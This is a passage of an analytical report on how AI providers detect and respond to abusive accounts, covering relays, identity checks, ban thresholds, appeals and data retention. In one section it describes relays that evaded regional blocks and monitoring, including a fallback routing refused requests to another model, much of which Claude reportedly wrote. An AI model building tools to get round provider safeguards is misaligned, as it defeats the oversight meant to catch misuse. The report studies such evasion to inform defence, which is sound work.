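The companies have said little in public. After the February accusations, The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Alleges 'Industrial-Scale Distillation Attacks' On Claude By Chinese AI Companies* (2026) found no official statement from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) covered the accusations against Alibaba for the Chinese newspaper Global Times, in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment by then. They quoted Tian Feng, who argued that distillation is a common technique and that the accusations were meant to hold back Chinese AI. Tian used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September.

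China's Commerce Ministry responded to similar American accusations against Moonshot after the company released its Kimi K3 model in July. The ministry said that the American side's actions "lack any actual evidence" and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation published by the Georgetown research centre CSET. The claim about American companies, even if true, does not address the allegations about false identities and forwarded customers, most of which Anthropic published later.

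The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that a different part of the Chinese government, the internet regulator, was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed sensitive user data to Claude. According to Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, the regulator summoned all seven laboratories, then concentrated on these two. As of 22 September, it had not decided on any penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. The investigation suggests that the regulator found the allegation plausible enough to question staff, but does not confirm that the companies forwarded the data.

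### Two relays that served biologists

A relay can hide its users' activity from a provider even when no rival laboratory is involved. Anthropic found one such platform, which served scientists in unsupported regions, after its classifier blocked a grant application about the chikungunya virus. The platform sent its users' traffic through the United States to get past the regional blocks and used a service with zero data retention, so Anthropic could not go back and read what they had asked.

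The platform's developers were easier to observe because they did their own programming with Claude outside the zero-retention arrangement, through resellers and accounts with invented identities. While doing so, they described academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to Claude's refusals. They also built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Claude wrote much of the later code for this fallback because the developers presented it as a way to deal with excessive refusals. As with the dating apps, the developers' own use of Claude probably revealed more about the service than its traffic did.

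Anthropic banned all the associated accounts in May 2026 and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists continued to reach Claude through companies with zero-retention arrangements. The chikungunya research continued, and Claude helped edit some of the written results.

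The other case involved the reseller's account mentioned earlier, through which more than a dozen unrelated customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer spent about an hour drafting a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The application described plans to work with live viruses at a state-associated laboratory.

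Claude's classifiers let the application through because the work was explicitly about weakening the virus and could be used for medicine as well as weapons. A summary of the account's activity would mostly have described the reseller's other customers. The registration details belonged to the reseller, so only the text of the application connected the request to a laboratory. Under zero data retention, even that connection would have been lost once Claude finished answering.

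### Labels for individual users

An honest API customer can help by telling the provider which requests come from the same person. OpenAI calls its version a safety identifier. The customer labels each request with a code that stays the same for each user, such as a hash of the user's email address, which is a scrambled form that does not show the address.

As OpenAI's *Safety checks* explains, the company can then act against one person instead of a whole organisation. It may delay an answer while it checks the request further, and if it is confident that the user has broken its rules, it blocks that user's identifier. Without identifiers, an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets a warning and loses access to the model if the requests continue beyond a set period, usually seven days. In the translation app, identifiers would split one mixed history into 5,000 separate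 ones, so OpenAI could examine the ten scam workers as it would any other accounts.

Those workers would still be unlikely to trigger an automatic block, because OpenAI currently describes these blocks as a response to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. The separate histories would be more useful to an investigator who already had a reason to look at the app.

Matching identifiers on two requests show only that the customer attributes both to the same user. OpenAI cannot independently check this, so a relay could attach a new identifier to every request or give all its customers the same one. Identifiers are also optional. A user whom OpenAI has blocked can return under a new identifier unless the app stops them from opening another account, and OpenAI leaves that to the app's developer.

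Honest intermediaries can pass these codes along. Vercel runs a gateway that connects apps to AI models. In *Safety identifiers*, it asks customers to send an opaque code for each end user and no personal information. For people who are not signed in, it suggests a session code. Someone who opens a new session would then appear to be a new user.

Blocking by identifier can also shut out innocent people. OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an identifier, so a biology student blocked by mistake would need a new one from the app's developer. But OpenAI asks developers to prevent blocked users from getting new identifiers.

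### Duties on developers

Providers also ask developers to know who their users are. OpenAI recommends that apps require users to register and log in, and suggests that asking for a credit card or identity card reduces the risk further. It recommends limiting how much text a user can send or receive. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* advises developers to consider blocking certain search terms and web addresses and warning users who attempt abuse.

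These measures give the developer a record to search when the provider reports a problem. They also use information the provider lacks. The translation company might notice that ten users signed up from one office and paste in messages from people who think they are in love, while its provider sees only the text to be translated.

But they depend on a developer who wants to stop the abuse. The studio behind the dating apps was itself the developer, and the biology platform was designed around what its scientists wanted. The threat of losing access is a strong incentive for a company with one account and 5,000 paying users, but a weak one for a relay that already has thousands of replacement accounts.

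Card and identity requirements exclude people without a payment card or identity documents, and OpenAI acknowledges that linking to an existing account may not suit every app. A student who releases a free tool may be unable to check users' identities at all. If a provider made such checks compulsory, large companies could absorb the cost much more easily than the student.

### Identity checks after a warning sign

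A provider can require identity checks only for accounts that already look suspicious. Anthropic may require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans the accounts of those who don't. Most customers therefore never have to hand over an identity document, which limits the loss of privacy.

A successful identity check shows that someone with acceptable documents is willing to take responsibility for the account, but not who types the requests. A reseller can pay a person to pass the check, or use somebody else's documents, and then send a dozen strangers' requests through the account.

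But buying identities is expensive for a large relay. Gressel and colleagues reported that identity documents cost $70 to $100 per profile. At that price, verifying a pool of 5,000 accounts would cost $350,000 to $500,000, and the relay would have to pay again after each mass ban. The invented scam office could verify its twelve accounts for $840 to $1,200, much less than it might take from one victim. The figures are rough because documents that satisfy a dating site may not pass a stricter check, but they suggest that identity checks would do far more damage to relays than to small groups of scammers.

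The signal that triggers the check can also flag people who have done nothing wrong, such as a traveller who logs in from an unsupported country or someone who shares a VPN with a reseller. Some will lack suitable identity documents, and others will have good reasons not to send theirs to an AI company. If the company bans everyone who fails to verify, it will ban these people along with resellers who have abandoned a fake account.

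### Verified organisations and trusted access

Verifying an organisation instead checks whether a company, university or laboratory exists and has authorised the account. This is useful for API customers, who usually act for an organisation. It also gives the provider somebody to contact if a key is stolen or an app's users cause trouble.

Fraudsters can exploit the benefits of a recognised status. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on education, security research and start-up accounts because relays and other fraudsters most often used these to set up fake accounts. Customers can also hide behind a real company. MiniMax used a shell company with no obvious connection to it, so a search of company records might have confirmed that the shell company existed without revealing its link to MiniMax.

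The groups that Anthropic had to check more strictly are among those with the least paperwork. A new start-up may have no revenue or website, and an independent security researcher may have no employer. Stricter checks will turn away more of these legitimate applicants along with the fraudsters.

Trusted-access programmes go further and give approved users abilities that the provider withholds from everyone else. Anthropic concluded from its biology cases that this is the only safe way to offer its models' most advanced biological abilities. OpenAI has an access programme for life sciences work. A provider can ask applicants who they are, where they work and what they need the model for, and it can require them to accept data retention so that investigators can examine the records later. Approved users could also lose their approval if they misuse the model, whereas a relay's anonymous customers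 have no such status to lose.

Approving a user does not establish what they will do with the results. Working scientists wrote the chikungunya application, but Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the work into a weapon, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In another case, a researcher with credible institutional ties exchanged thousands of messages with Claude about bird flu while hiding behind a rented American server and an anonymous email address. A genuine scientist can also share a login with unapproved colleagues.

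Trusted access would probably exclude many people doing legitimate work, especially scientists in countries where the provider does not operate. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Researchers who cannot get approval may turn to relays, as the dozens of scientists on the chikungunya platform already had.

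## From a signal to a decision about an account

A provider can vet scientists one by one for a small access programme, but it has to start from automatic flags when it reviews millions of ordinary accounts. When abuse is rare, most of those flags will be wrong.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusive operations. Its detector catches 90% of the abusive accounts and has a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 900 abusive accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so only 8% of the flagged accounts are abusive. If the provider banned every flagged account, it would ban 11 honest accounts for each abusive one. If an investigator instead spent 15 minutes reviewing each flagged account, the work would take about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work.

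A second signal can greatly reduce false positives. Suppose it catches 80% of abusive accounts, has a false positive rate of 1% and is independent of the first. If the provider keeps only the accounts that both signals flag, 720 abusive accounts and about 100 honest ones remain. Precision rises to 88%, and the investigator could review them all in about five weeks. However, requiring both signals misses 280 of the 1,000 abusive accounts, compared with 100 for the first signal alone.

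### Why two signals may be worth little more than one

The second signal worked so well because it cleared 99% of the honest accounts that the first had flagged. Real signals rarely do that, because whatever caused the first signal to flag an honest account often causes the second to flag it too.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others were using it to carry them out. Someone who pastes in a suspicious message and asks whether it is genuine submits the same text as the scammer who wrote it, so a detector for scam scripts might flag both users. A second detector that looks for discussion of fees and bank transfers will flag many of the same worried people.

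If the second signal flags 1% of honest accounts in general but 30% of the honest accounts that the first signal has already flagged, about 3,000 honest accounts remain alongside the 720 abusive ones, and precision is 19%. Multiplying the two published false positive rates would wrongly give a precision of 88%.

To measure how much two signals' false positives overlap, a provider's investigators could take 200 random accounts that the first signal flagged, about 183 of which would be honest, and count how many of the honest ones the second signal also flags. Two signals are more likely to be independent if they come from different kinds of evidence, such as a payment card and the content of a request. Even these can both flag an honest account, since a traveller may use both a VPN and a virtual card.

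### Choosing a response

The provider has options between doing nothing and banning an account. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists warnings, limits on access and termination, and OpenAI considers how serious a violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before. The table sets out the main choices.

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Weakness against an operation |
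|---|---|---|
| Watch the account | An investigator may read private conversations | Victims keep losing money |
| Limit its requests | Slower work | Operators spread the work over more accounts |
| Ask for identification | Handing over documents, or losing access | Operators can pay someone to pass |
| Block one capability | Losing that function | Operators do without it or use another model |
| Ban the account | Losing access and perhaps work in progress | Operators buy a replacement |
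| Ban a linked group | A whole firm or family may lose access at once | Accounts the provider missed carry on |

A simple rule shows why weak evidence can justify a mild response but not a severe one. Let p be the probability that an account is abusive, B the harm that a response prevents if the account is abusive, and C the harm that the response causes if the account is not. The response is worthwhile when pB is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/(B + C).

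If a wrongful ban does as much harm as a correct ban prevents, the provider should ban only when p is above 50%. Accounts flagged by both independent signals are above that threshold, at 88%, while those flagged by the overlapping signals are below it, at 19%. If a temporary limit does an honest customer one-twentieth of the harm it would prevent at a scam office, the threshold falls to about 5%, and the first signal alone would justify the limit. These ratios are invented. In practice B, the harm prevented, is especially hard to estimate, partly because a ban prevents little harm if the operator has a new account within the hour.

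Warnings do the least harm to honest customers, but operators who receive one also learn that the provider has noticed them. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals*, warnings to API customers depend on thresholds of violations across the whole account. Violations by any of the translation app's 5,000 users would therefore count towards the same warning.

Blocking a capability works best when an operation depends on one function. Scammers in a network that OpenAI banned in 2026 generated images of forged passports and legal notices, and also sent translations to victims. Blocking image generation would have interfered with the forgeries but not the translations.

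Asking for identification can be hard on customers. In October, Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after verifying their identity with Russian documents. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic said it used verification for security and compliance but had not addressed these complaints or confirmed that nationality was the reason. If it was, these customers lost access because they did what the company asked. A passport shows a person's citizenship, which is poor evidence of where they live and no evidence that they resell access.

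A ban on a linked group needs the strongest evidence, because one mistake affects everyone in it. In April 2026, Anthropic's automated safeguards suspended more than 60 accounts at Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm, cutting employees off from workflows and data, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Wrongly Suspends Fintech Firm's Accounts, Disrupting Operations* (2026). The accounts did belong together. The error was apparently in the judgement that their users had done something wrong, so better linking would not have prevented it.

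A provider could reduce that risk by requiring separate evidence of abuse from more than one account before banning the group, or by pausing the accounts most weakly linked to it while a person reviews them. For the twelve-account scam office, the table of payments and two workers' coaching requests might be enough to ban all twelve, but a shared office address and one odd prompt would not be.

### Acting now or mapping the operation first

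Investigators who find one bad account often have reason to leave it open for a while. It may lead them to others, and once an account is banned, the operators know to change their cards, devices and habits. If the provider bans four of the office's twelve accounts on Monday, the operators can keep using the other eight, which may be harder to find by Friday.

If the office takes $3,000 a day from victims, watching it for two more weeks before acting costs them $42,000. By then the provider also knows that its model is helping to take the money, which puts it in a different position from a provider that never detected the operation.

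A provider that stores conversations can ban an account and keep studying its records, so banning early does not have to end the investigation. Anthropic used what it recovered from one Claude account to map the whole Malaysian election platform, including parts that ran on X. Waiting to ban is useful mainly for collecting evidence that does not exist yet, such as the next staff report or the next account to use the same card. It is also more useful under zero data retention, because the provider has few old records to study.

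Early action has worked in at least one case. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was using Claude to build a surveillance product for sorting social media users in Iran and the Gulf by location, demographic group and politics. Anthropic connected the work to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, which appears from open sources to be an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor. The product was still a pilot, and its builders had created more than 255 fake personas but apparently hadn't used them yet. Anthropic found no evidence that the later stages, which could have included phishing, had reached real targets. If Anthropic had waited, it might have learned who the customers were, but some of the people in the database might have been harmed.

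A sensible rule would set a deadline for observation and shorten it when people are losing money or are in danger. Meanwhile, the provider could limit the accounts and warn the platforms where the operators contact victims. In the case of the scam office, closing the workers' messaging accounts might protect more people than banning the workers from the AI provider's service, since they could translate love letters with another tool.

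### Advertising or astroturfing

Investigators sometimes know exactly what an account has done but still have to decide whether it broke the rules. Anthropic had to do this in case GTG-54004, in which the Kenyan marketer used the same template, word for word, for political posts and shop promotions. OpenAI had tipped Anthropic off about someone who returned to OpenAI's platform after earlier enforcement, and Anthropic then searched its own accounts for coordinated political activity in Kenya. Anthropic does not say whether the marketer was that person.

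The marketer gave Claude topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 posts, each with a character count. Many praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking up before the 2027 election. In several sessions, Claude packaged the posts in a small tool with a button to copy them all.

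One of the retail jobs turned a promotional announcement into posts that looked like ordinary people's comments, with a link in every fifth post. Anthropic noted that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers for this kind of work. It found no government involvement, and it gave the political campaign the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale because the posts had not reached real people outside the network.

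Most of this would be normal at an advertising agency, where staff write in batches, count characters, choose hashtags and repeat a message that a client has approved. A request to make text sound more natural is also weak evidence of misuse, because copywriters want that too. Astroturfing, which means disguising an organised campaign as spontaneous public support, depends on who appears to be speaking. A shop that publishes fifty model-written posts from its own account is advertising, but a marketer who writes fifty posts in the voices of unconnected customers is deceiving readers if they cannot tell that one person wrote them all.

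The strongest evidence in the Kenyan case was therefore the marketer's instruction to make the posts look like grassroots commentary rather than a coordinated campaign, which described the deception to the model. A more discreet marketer would have asked for "50 varied comments about electricity prices", and Anthropic would have needed evidence from X about whether one person controlled the accounts that posted them, or whether influencers had disclosed that they were paid.

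By this test, some of the retail work was astroturfing too. Whether a post is astroturfing doesn't depend on its subject, since a minister may advertise openly and a shop may invent satisfied customers. Anthropic's rules have moved in a similar direction. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* that, from 12 November 2026, the rules ban networks of fake sites meant to influence search results and AI answers, but no longer impose a blanket ban on personalised vote targeting by campaigns.

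Anthropic removed both the account and the organisation it belonged to, which also ended any honest work the marketer was doing there. Removing a whole organisation is easier to defend when the user is one person who openly asked for deception than when one employee in an agency of thirty did so. OpenAI's comparable case was Stop News, a Russian influence operation apparently run by a marketing company. The operation's accounts also produced advertisements for Russian businesses, some of which promoted unlicensed gambling, so commercial work does not always count in an account's favour.

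### When an operator may also be a victim

There can also be doubt about the person using an account. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026) describes a network that probably worked in or around Poipet, a Cambodian border city known for scam compounds. WhatsApp gave OpenAI the lead. The people using the accounts ran romance, investment and gambling scams, and some posed as police officers to demand fines for invented crimes.

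They also used ChatGPT to run the business. They created advertisements for "chatter" jobs that promised flights, meals, accommodation and work permits, recorded workers' debts, wage deductions and disciplinary fines, and translated discussions of overstayed visas. Some conversations were about apparent detention, escape attempts and whether trafficked people could be prosecuted for scams they had been forced to commit.

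OpenAI said it could not determine any individual's circumstances from this. A question about escape may come from a captive worker, or from a manager after somebody has run away. Several people may share one login. The same debt ledger is evidence of fraud by the organisation and of coercion by whoever keeps it.

OpenAI banned the accounts and shared evidence with other companies and the authorities. Stopping the scams protected victims outside the compound, and it would be hard to justify leaving the accounts open just because some of their users were coerced. But a ban does not free the coerced workers. Gressel and colleagues found that managers in such compounds enforced strict quotas, so a worker who loses a translation tool may be punished for falling behind. The worker may also lose one of the few places to ask privately about the law or how to get help.

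A police referral carries greater risks and could do more good. It might help find people who are being held, but it might also link a worker by name to hundreds of messages to fraud victims, without any evidence that the worker sent them under threat. Workers are aware of this danger, and some at a scam centre in Myanmar that OpenAI disrupted in 2025 had asked ChatGPT what penalties people faced if they were caught.

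In its account of the Cambodian case, OpenAI does not explain how it presented possible trafficking victims to the authorities. In a careful referral, a provider could identify the organisation and its managers first, include the evidence of debts and detention, and state clearly that some account holders may be victims. It could also consult an anti-trafficking organisation before sending names. None of this would require the provider to decide who was guilty, which it cannot do from chat logs.

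Coercion matters for later decisions too. If a worker who was forced to run scams leaves the compound and applies for an account, a permanent ban linked to their passport or phone number would block them as if they had been in charge. An appeals reviewer should be able to consider the coercion, although a scam boss could also claim to have been coerced.

### Operators who return

Bans often interrupt an operation without ending it. OpenAI reported that large scam centres usually change some of their behaviour and try to restart after a disruption. When WhatsApp banned one centre's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had made false reports, apparently to keep their existing victims while they rebuilt.

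The Stop News operation came back after OpenAI exposed it in October 2024, but it used AI differently. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators made far fewer images with ChatGPT than before and wrote more text, including scripts for short videos. They also had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video generators. The French agency VIGINUM had observed a steep fall in the operation's use of AI images after Meta and OpenAI published their reports, so exposure seems to have affected its methods.

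Its audience remained small. The main X account had 172 followers in August 2025, although one TikTok video had about 63,000 views. The small audience does not prove that the ban worked, because the operation may never have had much reach. OpenAI first rated the operation three on the Breakout Scale, partly because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. Researchers later showed that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those websites, and OpenAI lowered the rating to two.

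Banned operators can also move to a competitor. In 2024, OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z. In 2025, Anthropic exposed an operation on its own service, and OpenAI recognised from Anthropic's report that the same actor was behind A2Z. A provider that tracked only whether banned operators returned to its own platform would have recorded the first ban as a success.

Anthropic says it expects some banned operators to return. After it banned the Bangladeshi fake-news producer's 29 accounts, it built detectors for the way the person worked, because they could get around a simple block with a new payment card and email address. Relays return fastest, sometimes within days. Providers could show how much bans achieve by reporting how long identified operators take to return and how much they do before they are banned again, but the published cases include only scattered examples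 of this information.

### Passing leads between companies

Tips like WhatsApp's can go in both directions. In 2025, OpenAI and Meta each gave the other information about scammers that led to further enforcement. Anthropic publishes some indicators, such as domain names and social media handles, and shares others only with industry partners or authorities.

In these examples, companies shared what they knew about particular operations. The reports do not describe the terms of this sharing, such as how certain the sender has to be, how long the recipient may keep an indicator, or who tells the recipient if the indicator proves wrong. Standing rules would matter more as the number of tips grows. Privacy law also limits what companies can share.

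A tip can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose one provider mistakenly flags a translator and sends her email address to another, which raises her risk score and bans her. If the first provider then treats that ban as confirmation, the two companies appear to agree, although the second had no evidence of its own. The recipient therefore needs to look for its own evidence, as Anthropic did in the Kenyan case. It also helps if the sender explains what it observed, because "this card paid for six accounts that sent forged court notices" is easier to check than "this card is suspicious".

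### What ban and appeal figures reveal

Anthropic is unusually open about how many accounts it bans. But its totals cover all violations, including accounts from unsupported countries, and do not separate hybrid operations from lone users.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
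| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

Anthropic banned fewer accounts in early 2025 than in the previous six months. In early 2026, it banned almost eight times as many as in late 2025. The rise could reflect more abuse, more customers, better detection or a few very large pools of relay accounts. Outsiders cannot tell without a breakdown of the bans by reason.

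The share of appeals that succeeded also rose. Anthropic overturned about 1,500 bans in late 2024 (4% of appeals), 1,700 in late 2025 (3%) and 42,000 in the first half of 2026 (nearly 11%), according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. Either the company had wrongly banned more of the people who appealed, or its reviewers had become more willing to correct mistakes.

Neither figure is a false positive rate, which would require the number of honest accounts Anthropic checked as well as the number it wrongly banned. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months, or 0.4% of its bans. But more than 96% of bans drew no appeal. If those bans were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably well below that, because someone running a relay who loses a thousand disposable accounts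 has little reason to appeal, although honest people may also give up without appealing.

Appeals succeed more often on social media than with AI providers. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed under the EU's law on online services. This difference does not show that AI providers make fewer mistakes, because many of those decisions concerned single posts, which are easier to reconsider than a pattern across twelve accounts.

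Independent review of account bans has barely begun to work even for social media. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) counted more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts in the centre's first months of accepting such cases. Platforms supplied the relevant content in fewer than 150 of them, and the centre disagreed with the platform in 35% of those. When the platform did not supply the content, the centre usually decided for the user by default, which does not oblige the platform to restore anything.

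The centre asks platforms for the last post that broke the rules, but a ban based on a shared payment card, matching work shifts and a common prompt template has no such post. A reviewer would need to see these links and know how rare they are, and the provider might refuse to share them in case the operators learned what gave them away. One solution would be to show the full evidence to an independent reviewer and give the customer a shorter explanation that an honest translator could at least answer, such as "we believe this account belongs to a group that runs a dating scam".

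The appeal process also has to be quick enough to help the user. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reported that Belo could appeal only through a web form, which other users said they had been filling in for months without success. Belo got its accounts back after it complained publicly, which works better for a company than for a student. Anthropic now lets members of a suspended organisation request a review from the login screen. Banned users can also log in to export their data, which would have reduced some of the damage to Belo, although Anthropic may restrict this depending on the violation.

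OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives headline figures for government requests and child safety reports, but no total for bans or appeals. OpenAI publishes separate moderation data for the EU, where it counts some warnings as suspensions, according to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. Reading those suspensions as bans would overestimate how many people lost access. In August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act's strictest rules, and OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026).

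Both companies' threat reports and headline figures omit the error rates that would matter most for hybrid operations: how often a link between two accounts proves false, how many legitimate accounts a group ban typically includes, and how many honest people fail an identity check. They also give no estimate of how many operations the companies miss.

A provider could at least estimate what share of its bans are wrongful without waiting for appeals, by having investigators review 1,000 randomly chosen bans, including those that nobody contested. If 20 proved wrong, the provider would estimate about 230,000 mistakes among 11.4 million bans, with an error range of roughly 150,000 to 350,000. The reviewers should not be the people who made the original decisions, and they should separately record cases where too little evidence survives to judge.

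## What monitoring costs in privacy, and ways to reduce it

An investigator can re-examine a ban only if the provider kept the evidence behind it. Detection depends on stored records too, because the links between an operation's accounts may take weeks to appear. A provider cannot know in advance which accounts will matter, so it also has to keep and compare the histories of customers who have done nothing wrong.

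An exchange classifier reads everyone's requests but can discard each one immediately after judging it. A monitor that compares accounts to find hybrid operations has to keep data for longer, which further reduces privacy. If 1,000 of a provider's 10 million accounts were abusive, the monitor would hold data on 9,999 honest accounts for every abusive one. The monitor that Brown and colleagues built can also show a language model several customers' conversations at once, so one person's text may help decide whether another person's request goes through.

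Many of the people exposed by monitoring are not customers. The workers in the invented scam office paste in their victims' letters, names and money worries. An honest lawyer may also paste in a client's secrets. Neither the victims nor the client agreed to the provider's terms.

### What each signal exposes

| Signal | Data needed | Who else is exposed | Less intrusive substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
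| Content | Prompts, outputs and uploaded files | Victims, clients, patients and anyone else the text mentions | Short automated labels, with full text kept only for flagged accounts |
| Timing | The time of every request | Colleagues who share the account | Hourly totals, deleted after a few weeks |
| Device and network | Network addresses and browser details | Families, offices and VPN users with the same address | A coded address, with a new code each month |
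| Payment | Card and billing details | The relative or employer who pays | A code from the payment processor that shows only whether two cards match |
| Identity documents | A passport scan and a selfie | People whose stolen documents an operator uses | A pass or fail result, with the images deleted |
| Links between accounts | All of the above, compared across customers | Everyone who shares a card, an office or a template with a suspect | A search that starts only from accounts already under suspicion |

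The payment code preserves almost all the evidence a defender needs, since it still shows that one card bought four subscriptions. Other substitutes lose more. If a provider keeps only the label "translation of a personal letter", it cannot later notice that three workers wrote to the same victim. Searching outward from known suspects exposes far fewer people, but it can miss abusive accounts. Facebook's SynchroTrap compared everyone's actions, and the company's other defences had missed most of the accounts it caught.

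A month of request times can show when someone sleeps, when they were ill and which day of the week they keep for worship, even if nobody reads the requests themselves.

### When stored records leak or frighten people

A breach does the most lasting damage when it exposes identity documents, because customers can cancel a card but can't change their date of birth. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that a breach at a customer-service contractor might have exposed photos of about 70,000 users' government IDs, which the contractor had used to review appeals about age. An AI provider that asks wrongly banned customers for a passport when they appeal would build up a similar collection. A leak also helps scam operators, who buy such documents for fake profiles.

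A provider may have to keep text past its deletion date for legal reasons. In 2025, a New York court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case. The requirement to keep newly deleted conversations lasted more than four months. It did not cover business customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had nothing of theirs to preserve.

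Monitoring can also change what people are willing to ask. Diab argues in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* that people use chatbots to explore difficult emotions, and that these conversations will change or stop if users think anything they type could trigger a police report. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that visits to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after Edward Snowden revealed the US government's mass surveillance in June 2013. This is only indirect evidence about chatbots, since Wikipedia's readers were worried about a government rather than a company's fraud team.

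If the effect carries over, it could make fraud worse, because many people use ChatGPT to check whether a message is a scam. Someone who is embarrassed about sending money to a stranger may not ask for advice if they expect an investigator to read their question.

### Retention rules at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

Until June 2026, a business with zero data retention could generally use the strongest commercial models without the provider keeping its text. Under *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic now keeps prompts and outputs from Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which it calls covered models, for 30 days, even if a customer previously had zero retention. Nothing changed for consumer accounts, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

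Google sells its own models and those of Anthropic and OpenAI through its cloud service, and its terms depend on the model. In August 2026, Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* listed a form that customers could use to ask to opt out of logging. By November, Google Cloud had stopped listing the form, added OpenAI's newest models to the group for which it logs everything, and created a separate category for a version of Gemini 4 with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google's *Abuse monitoring* sets a different retention period for developers who use the Gemini API directly.

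| Service | What the company keeps | Exceptions and human review |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, standard terms | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or to protect the service or other people |
| OpenAI API, zero data retention | No text after processing | Images that may show child sexual abuse go to manual review |
| Anthropic covered models, standard terms | Prompts and outputs, 30 days | A small group of reviewers may read flagged content, which Anthropic can keep longer |
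| Gemini API | Prompts, context and outputs, 55 days | Authorised employees may read flagged content |
| Google Cloud, most models | Suspicious prompts only, up to 90 days | Customers with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default |
| Google Cloud, "Advanced AI" models from Anthropic and OpenAI | All prompts and responses, up to 30 days | Authorised employees may read flagged prompts. Some customers can get zero retention with the model maker's approval |
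| Google Cloud, restricted Gemini 4 model | Prompts and responses, up to 30 days, in the customer's own environment | No human review for customers with a master agreement |

Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI may withdraw it from a specific customer for particular models, after written notice, if that is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then store the content its classifiers flag and have people read it. When a Google Cloud customer lets a model consult Google Search, Google stores search queries and related context for up to three days, and the customer cannot turn this off, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

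Consumers have less control. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years and their safety classifier scores for up to seven. According to Terms.Law, Google keeps Gemini app chats for 72 hours even when the user has turned off activity saving, and it can keep any it selects for human review for three years.

### The dispute over zero data retention

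Anthropic's argument for keeping data is essentially the same as the argument for account-level monitoring. Stored traffic can help reveal attackers who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work, and it also helps reveal stolen API keys. In an August risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that its data-retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

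In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic reports that business customers mostly accepted the security argument but objected to where their data would go. Banks and hospitals have rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and those rules exclude reviewers at Anthropic. When a new company holds their data, they also have to notify their own clients and rewrite contracts. In the same document, Anthropic announced a way to address these objections.

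By then OpenAI was competing on the issue. On 19 August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, an automated system that looks for patterns across a customer's related requests. The text stays on the customer's own infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. OpenAI's staff learn only the type of activity and its severity. About two weeks later, Anthropic backed away from its data retention requirement (Willing, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, 2026). The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, also lets customers store the data themselves. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention.

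Within three months, Anthropic went from calling retention essential to offering a temporary period without it. Competition probably explains the timing better than any new evidence about misuse. The final design may still preserve most of what Anthropic wanted, because it stores the data and lets automated systems search it.

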